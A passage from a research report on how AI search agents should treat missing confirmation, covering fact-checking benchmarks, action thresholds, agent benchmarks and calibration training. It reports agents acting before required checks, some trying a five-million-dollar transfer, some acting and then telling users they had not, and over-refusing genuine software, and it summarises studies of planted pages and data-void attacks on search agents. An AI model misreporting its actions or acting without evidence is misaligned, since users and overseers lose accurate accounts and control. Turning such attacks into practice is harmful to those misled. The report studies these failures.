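A third video, which was real, showed President Biden's difficulties with a teleprompter and a border briefing on 29 February 2024. The search checker found reports of similar incidents but none for that date, and treated that absence as a sign of fabrication. The other checker's output stated that February 2024 had only 28 days, although 2024 was a leap year.

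Luo and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and didn't count how often silence misled the system. Overall, the system wrongly labelled 23% of the real videos in a Chinese collection as fake, compared with 11% in an English one. Poor searches for local Chinese events could explain part of that gap, but the collections differ in other ways too. The system also had to call every video either real or fake, so it couldn't answer "unconfirmed".

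### Noticing that something is missing

CROWN-QA's instructions assume that the item is absent. In practice, the agent has to notice the absence itself, and it may have to notice several at once. If it lists the traces that a bridge collapse should leave, it then has to work out which ones are missing from its search results.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this skill in its simplest form in *AbsenceBench*. They gave a model a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers removed, and asked which were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code. Comparing the two versions line by line was enough to find the answer.

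The score, known as F1, falls both when a model overlooks a missing line and when it names a line that isn't missing. Of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with an average of 71%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 70%. No model scored above 40% on computer code. Letting models reason before answering helped only modestly, and the reasoning was on average longer than the documents.

Added lines were much easier to find than deleted ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems instead of removing lines, the three models they tested found nearly all of them. The researchers' explanation is that a language model works by giving weight to pieces of the text in front of it, and a deleted line leaves nothing to give weight to. In support of this, scores rose by 35.7% on average when they put a marker where each deleted line had been.

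These models are from early 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The finding about markers is useful whatever the model, because software can add them. For example, an agent's list of expected traces could have a row for each trace, and the software could write "not found" in each empty row, so that the model's input contains a marker instead of a gap. This is a plausible extension of the finding, but Fu and colleagues didn't test search results.

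### Rare labels in a fact-checking contest

AVeriTeC is a contest in which automated systems check real claims that human fact-checkers have already judged. According to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), a system finds evidence on the web and then labels the claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or having conflicting evidence or cherry-picked facts. A correct verdict earns credit only if the evidence behind it is good enough.

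*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winner of the first contest scored 63%. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2025) reports that the next winner scored 33%. The lower score doesn't show that the systems got worse, because the second contest required models that anyone could download and run on a single graphics processor, allowed them at most one minute per claim, and graded the evidence differently.

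More tellingly, no system in the second contest scored above 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, for claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence, as Pavlíček and colleagues note. The convention has a label for missing evidence, but the systems hardly ever used it correctly.

AVeriTeC also did little to reward models for learning when silence justifies a "no". In a sample of 100 claims with the same proportions as the whole set, 66 were refuted, 21 were supported, seven lacked enough evidence and six had conflicting evidence. A program that always answered "refuted" would get 66% of the verdicts right.

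### "Not enough information" after a successful search

The label can also appear when a search has gone well. Pavlíček and colleagues traced 293 claims through a fact-checking system to see where its errors arose. The claims came from AVeriTeC and two Wikipedia-based datasets, FEVER and FEVER 2.0. A search step selected up to eight passages, the nine-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model judged the claim, and a program then applied rules to the verdict. In the first round, the system searched small collections containing only passages that human annotators had marked as relevant.

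The system labelled 34 claims "not enough information" even though the annotators had judged them true or false. For 33 of the 34, the passages the model was given included all the annotators' evidence. The model itself abstained on 15 of those 33, and the program's rules overrode its verdict of true or false on the other 18.

One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence explaining that the holiday honours those contributions. The model correctly reasoned that the claim was false, but gave "supported" as its verdict. A rule then detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

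Another rule called for an extra review of any claim that reported someone's words. It identified such claims from a list of verbs, and mistook the noun "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states" for one of those verbs. The review then withheld the verdict. The rules together cut the number of correct AVeriTeC verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100.

When another system answers "not enough information", the evidence may therefore have been among the passages it read all along.

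In four of the 15 cases where the model abstained, the evidence traced the claim to a satirical or fabricated news site. The annotators counted this as refuting the claim, while the model answered that the passages contained nothing about the event. The model's answer is defensible under the strict convention, because the annotators' verdict relies on an unstated argument from silence. It assumes that if a joke site is the only known source of a dramatic story, real reporters apparently found no such event.

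Pavlíček and colleagues also gave the same passages to ten models from eight families. Each model abstained on between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims that had a definite answer. The Qwen model with 9 billion parameters abstained least, while larger Qwen models with 27 billion and 122 billion parameters abstained on 37 and 28 claims. The researchers hadn't checked that the passages contained enough evidence to settle the claims, so some of the abstentions may have been right.

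### Near misses are harder than empty results

The study also shows that the system often failed to abstain when it had text on the right subject that didn't settle the claim. Annotators had labelled 65 of the Wikipedia claims "not enough information". For 39 of these, the small collections held nothing on the subject, and the system wrongly gave a verdict on only one. For the other 26, the collections held passages on a closely related claim, and the system wrongly gave a verdict on 15.

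In the second round, the system searched all of Wikipedia, where it could nearly always find something on the subject. It answered 14 of the 65 claims correctly, down from 49 with the small collections. Nearly all the errors were definite verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether the new passages justified those verdicts, so the system may sometimes have found evidence that the annotators had missed. Even so, an agent that searches the open web will find something on the subject far more often than it will find nothing.

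Searching more didn't solve the problem. Pavlíček and colleagues let the model choose its own searches on 714 further Wikipedia claims. It used almost nine model calls per claim and got 54.2% right, compared with 55.7% for a single search. It correctly abstained on 90 of the 238 claims that lacked enough information, compared with 67 for the single search. But it made enough extra errors on the other claims to cancel this gain, partly because the complete evidence reached the final judgement less often.

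## What should an agent do while confirmation is missing?

What an agent should do depends on more than the probability that the event happened. After a search tool that might not cover local news found no confirmation, the reported bridge collapse was about 6% likely. That is far too low for the agent to announce that the bridge has fallen, but a driver about to cross it would still want to hear about the report.

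### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the report is true once the search is over. Let N be the cost of acting if the report is false, and M the cost of failing to act if it is true. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × N, and not acting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is cheaper when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × N, which rearranges to

p > N / (N + M)

The threshold is therefore the harm from acting needlessly divided by the sum of that harm and the harm from failing to act when the event is real. If missing a real collapse is fifty times worse than giving a needless warning, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If the probability that the collapse happened is 6%, the agent should relay a warning and mark it as unconfirmed.

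Each possible action has its own threshold, because each has its own costs. The ratios below are illustrative.

| Action | Cost of missing a real collapse, relative to acting needlessly | Threshold | Justified at 6%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the road authority to check | 500 times | 0.2% | Yes |
| Pass on a warning marked unconfirmed | 50 times | 2% | Yes |
| Close the bridge | 5 times | 17% | No |
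| Publish the collapse as fact | One-ninth | 90% | No |

Network Rail's response to the fake Lancaster picture fits this rule. If a derailment is a thousand times worse than ninety minutes of delays, stopping the trains is justified at any probability above 0.1%.

M should count only the harm the action would prevent. If the police have already blocked the road, a warning would prevent almost no harm, so the threshold for issuing one rises.

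N, the harm of a needless warning, should include the loss of trust from false alarms. If the probability of a collapse is 6%, about sixteen warnings in seventeen would be needless, and people who keep receiving them may stop listening. If that makes a needless warning five times as harmful, missing a collapse is only ten times worse than a needless warning. The threshold for warning then rises to 9%, so the agent should not send a warning at 6%.

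The decision can also depend on how much the agent trusts its search tool. Most of the 6% comes from the 10% chance that the tool cannot detect the event at all. If the tool certainly worked and had a 95% chance of detecting the event, the figure would be 2.1%, barely above the threshold for a warning. With a 99% chance of detection, it would be 0.4%, and a warning would not be justified.

### When is another search worth its cost?

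An agent should search again only if some result would change what it does. Repeating the search with the same tool would not change its decision. The probability of a collapse stays above 4% no matter how many times that tool finds nothing, so the agent would give the warning anyway.

A second tool that fails for different reasons can change the decision. Suppose a needless warning counts as a loss of 1 and a missed collapse as a loss of 50. Warning immediately has an expected loss of 0.94, because the warning has a 94% chance of being needless. If the agent tries the second tool first, the tool has a 93% chance of finding nothing. In that case, the probability of a collapse falls to just under 1%, and the agent gives no warning. If the tool finds something, the probability rises to 75%, and the agent warns.

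If the agent searches first, the expected harm is about 0.45, nearly all of it from collapses that the second tool also misses. Searching therefore reduces the expected harm by about half a unit, so it is worth doing if the search itself causes less than half as much harm as a needless warning.

The main drawback of searching is usually delay. In this example, the benefit of searching disappears if about a fifth of the harm that a prompt warning would have prevented happens while the agent is still searching. With drivers approaching the river, a ten-second search is well within that limit, but an hour-long search probably isn't.

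Waiting, like searching, can turn up evidence, and its only drawback is delay. Waiting an hour helps an agent judge whether the bridge collapsed, because reports of a real collapse would appear in that time. Waiting rarely helps with the protest in the remote town, because most of the reports that are missing now will never appear.

If an action is easy to undo, the agent can act first and look for confirmation afterwards, as Network Rail did when it stopped the trains and sent inspectors. A bank transfer or a published accusation is hard to undo, so the agent has more reason to look for confirmation first.

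### What an unconfirmed answer should contain

"There are no reports of a collapse" leaves out most of what a reader needs. A better answer states which sources the agent searched, at what time, and what it would have expected to find there if the report were true. It also names any important source that the agent could not read. For the bridge, it could be worded like this:

> The reported bridge collapse is unconfirmed and probably false. A search of two local newspapers and the transport authority's website at 14:05 found no mention of it. If the bridge had fallen at noon, at least one of them would very likely have reported it by then. The local radio station's site would not load. It would be safer to take another route, if you can, until the authority confirms that the bridge is open.

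The answer about the protest would also begin with "unconfirmed", but the rest would differ:

> The protest is unconfirmed. A search of the regional newspaper and two national news sites at 14:05 found no reports of it. These outlets seldom cover small protests in this town, so the lack of reports is hardly any evidence that the protest didn't happen.

The time matters because readers may see the answer hours later. Stating the expectation lets them disagree with it. For example, someone who knows that both newspapers closed last year can see that the first answer is too confident.

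Anyone who passes the answer on also needs to include these details. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and was wrong about what the ship was carrying. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up the claim in the military's usual report format, which apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence work. Aircraft were in the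 air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and stopped the operation.

Commanders would have known what to check first if they had seen a line stating that the identification came from a chatbot and that nobody had confirmed it. Boarding a Chinese ship by mistake could have had terrible consequences, so boarding should have required strong evidence, far stronger than was needed to keep tracking the ship while somebody checked.

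CNN's story rests on four anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Schuler and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) both repeat CNN's account, so neither corroborates it.

### Do agents wait for the evidence they need?

Someone needed to establish what the ship was carrying before taking an irreversible step. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeActBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents establish the necessary facts before such a step. Its 656 invented cases cover areas such as customer service, law and finance, healthcare and smart-home control. In one case, a customer wants a refund for a duplicate charge. Before issuing it, the agent must look up the charge, confirm that it is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund, and check the amount.

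A program checks the order of events and records each fact the agent obtains, along with its source and subject. Reading that one charge was $49.99 doesn't establish the amount of another, even if the two match. An agent that issues the right refund without checking first fails the case.

In 86 of the cases, the agent only judges whether a proposed action should go ahead. In 175, it must investigate and then take no action. Another 131 require one action, and the remaining 264 require several actions that depend on one another. Lin and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools).

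Eight of the ten combinations judged more than 90% of the proposed actions correctly, but none completed more than about 61% of the single-action cases. In 37% to 67% of attempts at the single action, depending on the combination, the agent acted before finishing the required checks. Agents that finished the checks first nearly always completed the case correctly, so the weakness was mostly in knowing when they had enough evidence.

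Agents also stopped too early. When doing nothing was right, they gave up before completing the investigation 22% to 63% of the time. This caused no harm, but they had not established why the action was wrong. An agent that answers "unconfirmed" after one careless search has the same problem.

### Withholding one decisive record

Lin and colleagues then made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of the single-action cases. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash. The agents acted in 84% to 98% of cases when the record was available. When it was unavailable, the rate fell by 37 to 45 percentage points, but the agents still acted in about half the cases.

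In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted without the record, the agent used the tool that normally supplied it. That doesn't prove the agent noticed the record was missing before acting, because it may have requested something else from the tool or used it only afterwards.

The researchers next tried several ways of presenting the missing evidence. The table gives the number of cases, out of 43, in which each agent acted.

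| Condition | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record withheld | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| Withheld, with a warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Withheld, with the relevant tool responses laid out | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Withheld, with the requester's assurance that the record was fine | 6 | 10 | 6 |

The warning had no clear effect. Laying out the tool responses clearly helped only Qwen. All three agents became much less likely to act when the person making the request stated that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. This was the largest change, even though such a statement might be expected to reassure an agent.

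The agents were sensible not to rely on the assurance, since it came from the person who wanted the action and so wasn't independent confirmation. But it also gave them no new reason to think the action was wrong, so it is odd that they were more cautious when they received it. The assurance may have drawn their attention to the missing record, much as markers helped models notice deleted lines in AbsenceBench. The models may also have learned to distrust such assurances. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and neither is a reason to expect the same caution when nobody mentions the gap.

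The benchmark counts every action without complete evidence as a failure, regardless of the consequences, though a company might reasonably accept a 5% chance of wrongly refunding a few dollars. Requiring complete evidence suits payments and medical changes better than small, reversible actions. The experiment also used a small sample and did not include the Claude or GPT models.

### Do other tests agree?

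In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar tendency to act. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks for agents in simulated workplaces. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task, but a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask a question. For example, a user asks for a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a document, but the official registry lists the 2025 version as the approved one.

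Across 17 models, agents handled 80.6% of the first kind correctly and 59.1% of the second. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs, compared with at most 25% for random choices.

Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with 28% of pairs correct. Agents averaged 61% when a tool was missing or had openly failed. A search tool that returns an error may therefore make an agent more cautious than one that returns an empty list, although both can leave the agent without evidence.

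According to the threshold, an agent should require more evidence before acting when a mistake would do serious harm. The models showed no sign of this. They refused in 63% of the tasks that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 62% of those that only asked for information. Not every such change is serious, so the similar rates don't prove that the models ignored the possible harm entirely. But three models mistakenly tried to transfer five million dollars, and only the simulated account's low balance stopped them.

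When the problem became apparent only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had received the warning sign in a tool's output. This is stronger evidence than SafeActBench offers that agents can proceed despite having the relevant information. In some runs, an agent cancelled a flight and only then noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of runs on tasks that called for restraint, the agent acted and then told the user that it had not. Another 17.8% ended with neither an action nor an explanation, which is safe but leaves the user uninformed.

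The two studies differ on how often agents are too cautious. AgentAbstain found that every model except Claude Opus 4.7 was too ready to act. SafeActBench also found many agents stopping too soon, partly because it required them to investigate before deciding not to act. AgentAbstain mostly gives credit for a refusal without requiring investigation, so some of its successes might have counted as failures in SafeActBench.

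One proposed remedy takes part of the decision away from the model. Liu and colleagues describe a framework by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian in which a checkpoint blocks an action if the instructions, the evidence or the agent's authority is incomplete. The agent must then ask a question, make a limited check or hand the task to someone else. In the bridge example, a checkpoint could let the agent warn a user but stop it from publishing a report of the collapse unless it has recorded an independent source.

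### When someone fabricates the corroboration

An agent that acts only on corroborated reports gives hoaxers a reason to fabricate corroboration, as they did in the Columbian Chemicals hoax. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how well fabricated corroboration works on current search agents. The researchers placed invented pages among real search results for 44 questions about health, money, law and consumer technology. They counted an attack as successful if the agent recommended the product or service that the pages promoted.

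Success rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. One page that falsely claimed authority succeeded 14% of the time on average. Several pages that agreed and seemed to come from different kinds of sources succeeded 25% of the time, and 73% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash.

Adding more apparently distinct sources raised the success rate, but repeating one source didn't. The agents were right to give little weight to repetition, but they judged whether sources were independent by appearance. Pages that openly cited one another had an even higher success rate, 37%, though these also included a source with false authority. An agent that traced the citations back would have found a single origin and counted the pages as one source.

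Breaking news is especially vulnerable to hoaxes because people start searching before reliable reports exist. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) call a subject with little or no reliable coverage a data void. They created 56 data voids, published one page about each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page's content or a link to it appeared in 31% of the responses. When the chatbots used or cited the page, they attached a warning only 26.8% of the time. Sceptical questions from the user helped only slightly.

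A page like this makes any confirmation a search finds weaker evidence. Suppose the detection probability is 50% half an hour after the reported bridge collapse. With the usual false confirmation rate of 2%, finding corroboration would raise the estimated probability of a collapse from 30% to 91%. If the rate is 31% because somebody has prepared for the search, the same finding would raise it only to 41%.

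Guerra and colleagues assume that the hoaxer has also influenced the search terms people use, for instance by inventing a name. An agent should therefore search in its own words as well as the report's. It should also check sources it would have chosen before seeing the report, such as the city's transport authority.

Searching more widely offers some protection. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a review of attacks on agents that carry out long investigations, notes that cross-checking often weakens the influence of one planted page. Attackers do much better if they can place coordinated material in the results of every search. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that even limited exposure to misleading material could lead such agents to false conclusions. It tested two defences: instructions to verify evidence throughout the work, and a second agent that checked the finished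 report claim by claim.

Disbelieving everything also leads to errors. In a separate test by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had resisted every planted page, rejected the genuine agent software OpenClaw in eight of ten cases that contained no planted material. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and accepted invented add-ons for agents in 17 of 18 cases.

### When someone suppresses the corroboration

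An agent that treats every unconfirmed report as false gives people a reason to suppress true ones. If the agent reads only a few sites, they only need to keep the story off those sites or block the agent's crawler, even if the public can still read about the event elsewhere.

The agent can limit what people gain by suppressing reports if it allows for suppression when it sets the detection probability, as in the case of the kidnapped journalists. Suppose an accident at an army depot is 30% likely before the search, and there is a 50% chance that the army could hide a real accident from every source the agent can search. With the usual 95% detection probability for accidents that nobody hides, finding no reports lowers the estimate only to 19%.

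With the probability of an accident at 19%, the agent still can't report it as fact. But it can tell people nearby that the report is unconfirmed and that, because the army controls most of the information, the lack of news is only weak evidence that they are safe. If failing to warn people of a real accident is fifty times worse than warning them needlessly, a 19% chance is enough to justify the warning. This also avoids denying the accident just because news controlled by the army hasn't confirmed it.

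## How could an agent be trained to weigh silence correctly?

When an agent finds no report of an event, it has to estimate how likely its search was to find one if the event happened, and lower its belief accordingly. A search is less likely to find reports of a real event at a censored army depot or in a town with no reporter, so silence about those places should lower the agent's belief less. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a method for training a language model to weigh silence this way. Researchers have trained models in related skills, such as admitting a lack of evidence, stating honest probabilities, updating beliefs by Bayes' theorem and forecasting events. A developer could adapt these methods to silence, but no experiment has tested how well that would work.

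### The closest existing work

Most search agents are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), the leading agents mostly train on a score of one for the right answer and zero for anything else. Saying "I don't know" then scores the same as a wrong answer, so the agent loses nothing by guessing.

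In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) measured how this affects abstention. They took questions that Wikipedia can answer and hid the passages with the answers. Before training, the small model Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions. After 100 steps of training with the usual score, it abstained on only 3% to 14%.

Their alternative reward gives one point for a correct answer backed by the original source, and one point for abstaining when that source is hidden. Abstaining when the source is available earns zero, and a wrong answer costs λ points. If the agent has found the source and its answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. That is more than zero when

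p > λ / (1 + λ)

This is the threshold for acting from the previous section, where λ is the harm of a wrong answer and 1 is the benefit of a right one. The agent should answer when it is more than 20% sure if λ is 0.25, but only when it is more than 90% sure if λ is 9.

EchoSpec also trains agents to keep searching when the top results repeat a falsehood. When Yang and colleagues added eight paraphrases of a false claim to the collection, existing agents switched to the false answer on 58% to 73% of the questions they had got right. The paraphrases filled the top results, and the agents stopped searching before they reached the real source. EchoSpec's training cut that share to about 30%.

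This training still doesn't teach the agent how to weigh silence, because every question has an answer and the reward always favours abstaining when the source is hidden. The agent never sees a case where finding nothing is good evidence that an event didn't happen. It would learn to answer "unconfirmed" about both the bridge collapse and the protest in the remote town, with no reason to consider the collapse much less likely.

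### Rewards for honest probabilities

To teach that difference, a developer could reward the agent by scoring the probability it states with a proper scoring rule. Such a rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting what it really believes.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as one if the event happened and zero if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true probability of a bridge collapse after a failed search is 6%. An agent that answers 6% has an expected score of

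0.06 × (1 − 0.06)² + 0.94 × 0.06² = 0.0564

If the true probability is 0.06, an agent that answers zero has an expected score of 0.06 × 1² + 0.94 × 0² = 0.06, which is hardly worse than the 0.0564 it would get by answering 0.06. In general, if the true probability is p and the agent answers q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the second term depends on the answer, and for an error of six percentage points it is 0.0036.

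A logarithmic score is much harsher on false certainty. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. If the agent gives zero probability to the bridge having fallen, and it has fallen, the penalty is infinite.

| Agent's answer when the true probability is 6% | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 |
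| 20% | 0.076 | 0.31 |
| 6% | 0.056 | 0.23 |
| 1% | 0.059 | 0.29 |
| 0.1% | 0.060 | 0.42 |
| 0% | 0.060 | Infinite |

The difference between 6% and 0.1% matters to a driver. With a 2% threshold for warnings, 6% justifies a warning and 0.1% doesn't, yet the two answers have nearly the same Brier score.

Developers limit the logarithmic penalty to keep training stable. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) treated any answer below 0.1% as 0.1%, which capped the penalty at about 6.9. They trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, using a different proper score for each copy. They then tested the copies on 965 more questions.

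| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened, so the logarithmic reward produced more trustworthy probabilities. But the difference between the two rewards was small, and the main comparison used one training run per reward. The questions also weren't designed to test very low probabilities, where the two scores differ most. The right probability after silence is often a few per cent, so the logarithmic score is the better choice in theory, but there is still little evidence for this.

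### Calibration rewards

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions and state its confidence in each answer. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. A correct answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%.

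For part of the training, the researchers deliberately removed evidence. Each of 20,000 questions required facts from two paragraphs. A third of the examples included both, a third included only one, and a third included neither, and the researchers added irrelevant paragraphs to all of them. The model therefore had to notice when evidence was missing and lower its confidence.

On new questions of the same kind, the model trained with RLCR answered 62.1% correctly, compared with 63.0% for the model trained with the usual reward. Its confidence was more reliable, with a calibration error of 0.03 compared with 0.37. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, RLCR reduced the untrained model's calibration error from 0.40 to 0.21, while the usual reward raised it to 0.46.

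Calibration learned on one subject may not transfer to another. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) used a reward based only on the Brier score and cut calibration error on general knowledge questions from 42% to 16%. On unfamiliar maths questions, the error stayed at about 33%, although the model became better at ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones. Another successor, *RL-ARC* (2026), uses the confidence a model expresses while it reasons as well as the confidence attached to its final answer.

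Damani and colleagues warn against replacing the Brier score in their reward with a logarithmic score, which has no limit on its penalty. Suppose the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. If the model gives that answer and reports 50% confidence, it earns 0.5 for correctness and loses 0.69 to the logarithmic penalty on average, for a total of about −0.19. It could do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence, which earns zero. With the Brier score, the honest answer earns 0.25 on average and the deliberately wrong one still earns zero.

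If the developer fixes the claim in advance, an agent that judges a report has to give a probability that the bridge fell, and can't substitute a claim that is easier to get right. A logarithmic reward is therefore safer for judging reports than for answering open questions.

RLCR's main limitation for weighing silence is that it trains the model's confidence in its own answer. The model learns that it is probably wrong when a key paragraph is missing, but this doesn't teach it when a missing news story makes the reported event improbable.

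### Imitating a Bayesian reasoner

Another approach is to show a model the correct probabilities, or the decisions that follow from them. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a simulated flight-booking service. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the customer preferred. It has to work out from these choices how much the customer cares about price, duration, stops and departure time.

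With only 624 types of customer, a program could track the probability of each type and update it exactly by Bayes' theorem. It recommended the right flight 81% of the time after five rounds. The researchers trained some models to copy its recommendations, including its early mistakes, and trained others on recommendations that were always correct.

| Model | No extra training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian program |
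|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

A random choice would be right 33% of the time, so the untrained models had learned almost nothing from the customer. Copying the Bayesian program worked better than copying the correct answers, probably because the program's guesses follow from the evidence available in each round, while the correct answers in early rounds depend on facts that nobody could have known yet.

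The skill also carried over to other tasks. For hotels, which the models had not seen in training, accuracy rose from 36–41% to 59–66% with Bayesian training and to 48–56% with training on correct answers. For real products in a simulated web shop, a task for which an exact Bayesian program would be hard to write, accuracy rose from 43–59% to 69–73% with Bayesian training and to 61–66% with training on correct answers.

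*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) examined the internals of a model trained this way on the same kind of task. The model's middle layers encoded quantities from Bayes' rule, and its recommendations depended partly on them. Moving these internal beliefs into a model trained on correct answers gave that model some of the advantage.

A developer could write thousands of cases that give the prior, the sources searched and the time since the reported event, then have a program use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the event happened, given that the search found nothing. The model would train on those probabilities. For a reported bridge collapse with a 30% prior, the right answer would be 2% after a good search of local sources and 26% after a search of foreign newspapers. If the model trained only on the fact that the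 bridge was standing, both cases would have the same label.

The teacher has to be right about the detection probabilities, because the model will copy its errors too. Another language model would be a poor substitute for the formula. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained models to choose informative questions by copying various teachers. One teacher was a language model with 70 billion parameters. Its students predicted its moves more accurately than other students predicted their own teachers' moves, but in a task about identifying a hidden circuit, it chose the most informative question only 30% of the time.

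### Learning from forecasts

Forecasting also requires an agent to judge incomplete evidence, and its probabilities can later be checked against outcomes. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained OpenForecaster on about 50,000 questions with known outcomes. A reward that combined accuracy with the Brier score worked better than the Brier score alone, which gives a model little reason to look for the right answer when its confidence is low. With the combined reward, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time and made low-confidence guesses on hard questions. Such guesses are useful if their probabilities are well calibrated, but an agent could mislead people by reporting a guess without its probability.

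OpenForecaster was trained on articles already collected for it, so it got no practice in searching. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *AlphaBet* that it later made 8.3 search and reading calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the model it was trained from. An agent that learns to search less is less likely to find corroboration that exists.

AlphaBet trains an agent's searching and forecasting together. It took 1,028 events from Polymarket, a site for betting on future events, and created 3,965 tasks by asking about them on several dates before the outcome was known. On each date the agent could search only news published by then. It read articles, stated a probability for each possible outcome and later received a Brier score based on what happened. All the events took place after the model, GLM-4.5-Air, was released, so it couldn't have memorised the outcomes. The survey *LLM-based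 Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends reporting knowledge cutoffs for this reason.

On later events, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5% and the Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. This form of the score adds up the errors for every possible outcome, so it can be as high as two. A model trained on one date per event did worse, with a score of 0.668. Training on several dates per event helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome, when the least evidence was available.

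Ye and colleagues also measured the gains from better searching and better judgement separately. They gave articles found by the original and trained agents to several models that couldn't search. These models scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with the trained agent's articles. When the original and trained models read the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better. Most of the improvement came from how the model used its evidence, though part of it remained when neither model saw any articles.

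The same design could apply to events that may already have happened. The developer would ask whether a bridge had fallen by noon, rather than whether it will fall next month, and let the agent search at 12:04, 12:30 and 14:00. A proper score, averaged over many such events, would teach the agent that finding nothing at 14:00 is much stronger evidence against a collapse than finding nothing at 12:04.

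Asking about real events as they unfold would avoid the risk that the model has memorised the outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) already does this for forecasts. Its agent searches for evidence on questions that are still open, and receives a reward based on its Brier score once the outcome is known. One experiment continued this training for eight consecutive days.

### A common training step that creates false certainty

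A good scoring rule can still produce bad probabilities if the training algorithm distorts it. Most of these projects use GRPO, an algorithm that has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's score with the average for that question. The standard version then divides the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely those scores vary.

Dividing by the standard deviation is harmful when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the true probability of a collapse is 6%, and the model's answers are all close to 6%. A small change in the answer changes the Brier score about sixteen times as much if the bridge fell as if it stood. Because collapses are rare, this larger effect is needed to keep the answer from drifting to zero, and the division removes most of it.

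Ye and colleagues derive a formula for the probability that training then favours. With these numbers it gives about 0.4%, far below the true 6% and low enough for the agent to cancel a warning to drivers. In their experiments, the standard version made the model's probabilities too extreme but left its choice of the most likely outcome about as accurate as before, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

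Yang and colleagues found a related problem with λ, their penalty for wrong answers. If two of eight attempts abstain and the other six give wrong answers, the standard version credits each abstention with 1.73 and each wrong answer with −0.58, whether λ is 0.1 or 10. The developer therefore can't use λ to control how cautious the agent becomes. With λ at 0.1, the agent should answer whenever it is more than about 9% sure, but within 50 training steps it was abstaining on 61% to 79% of answerable questions.

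The remedy in both papers is to subtract the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation.

### Models that learned to recognise an empty page

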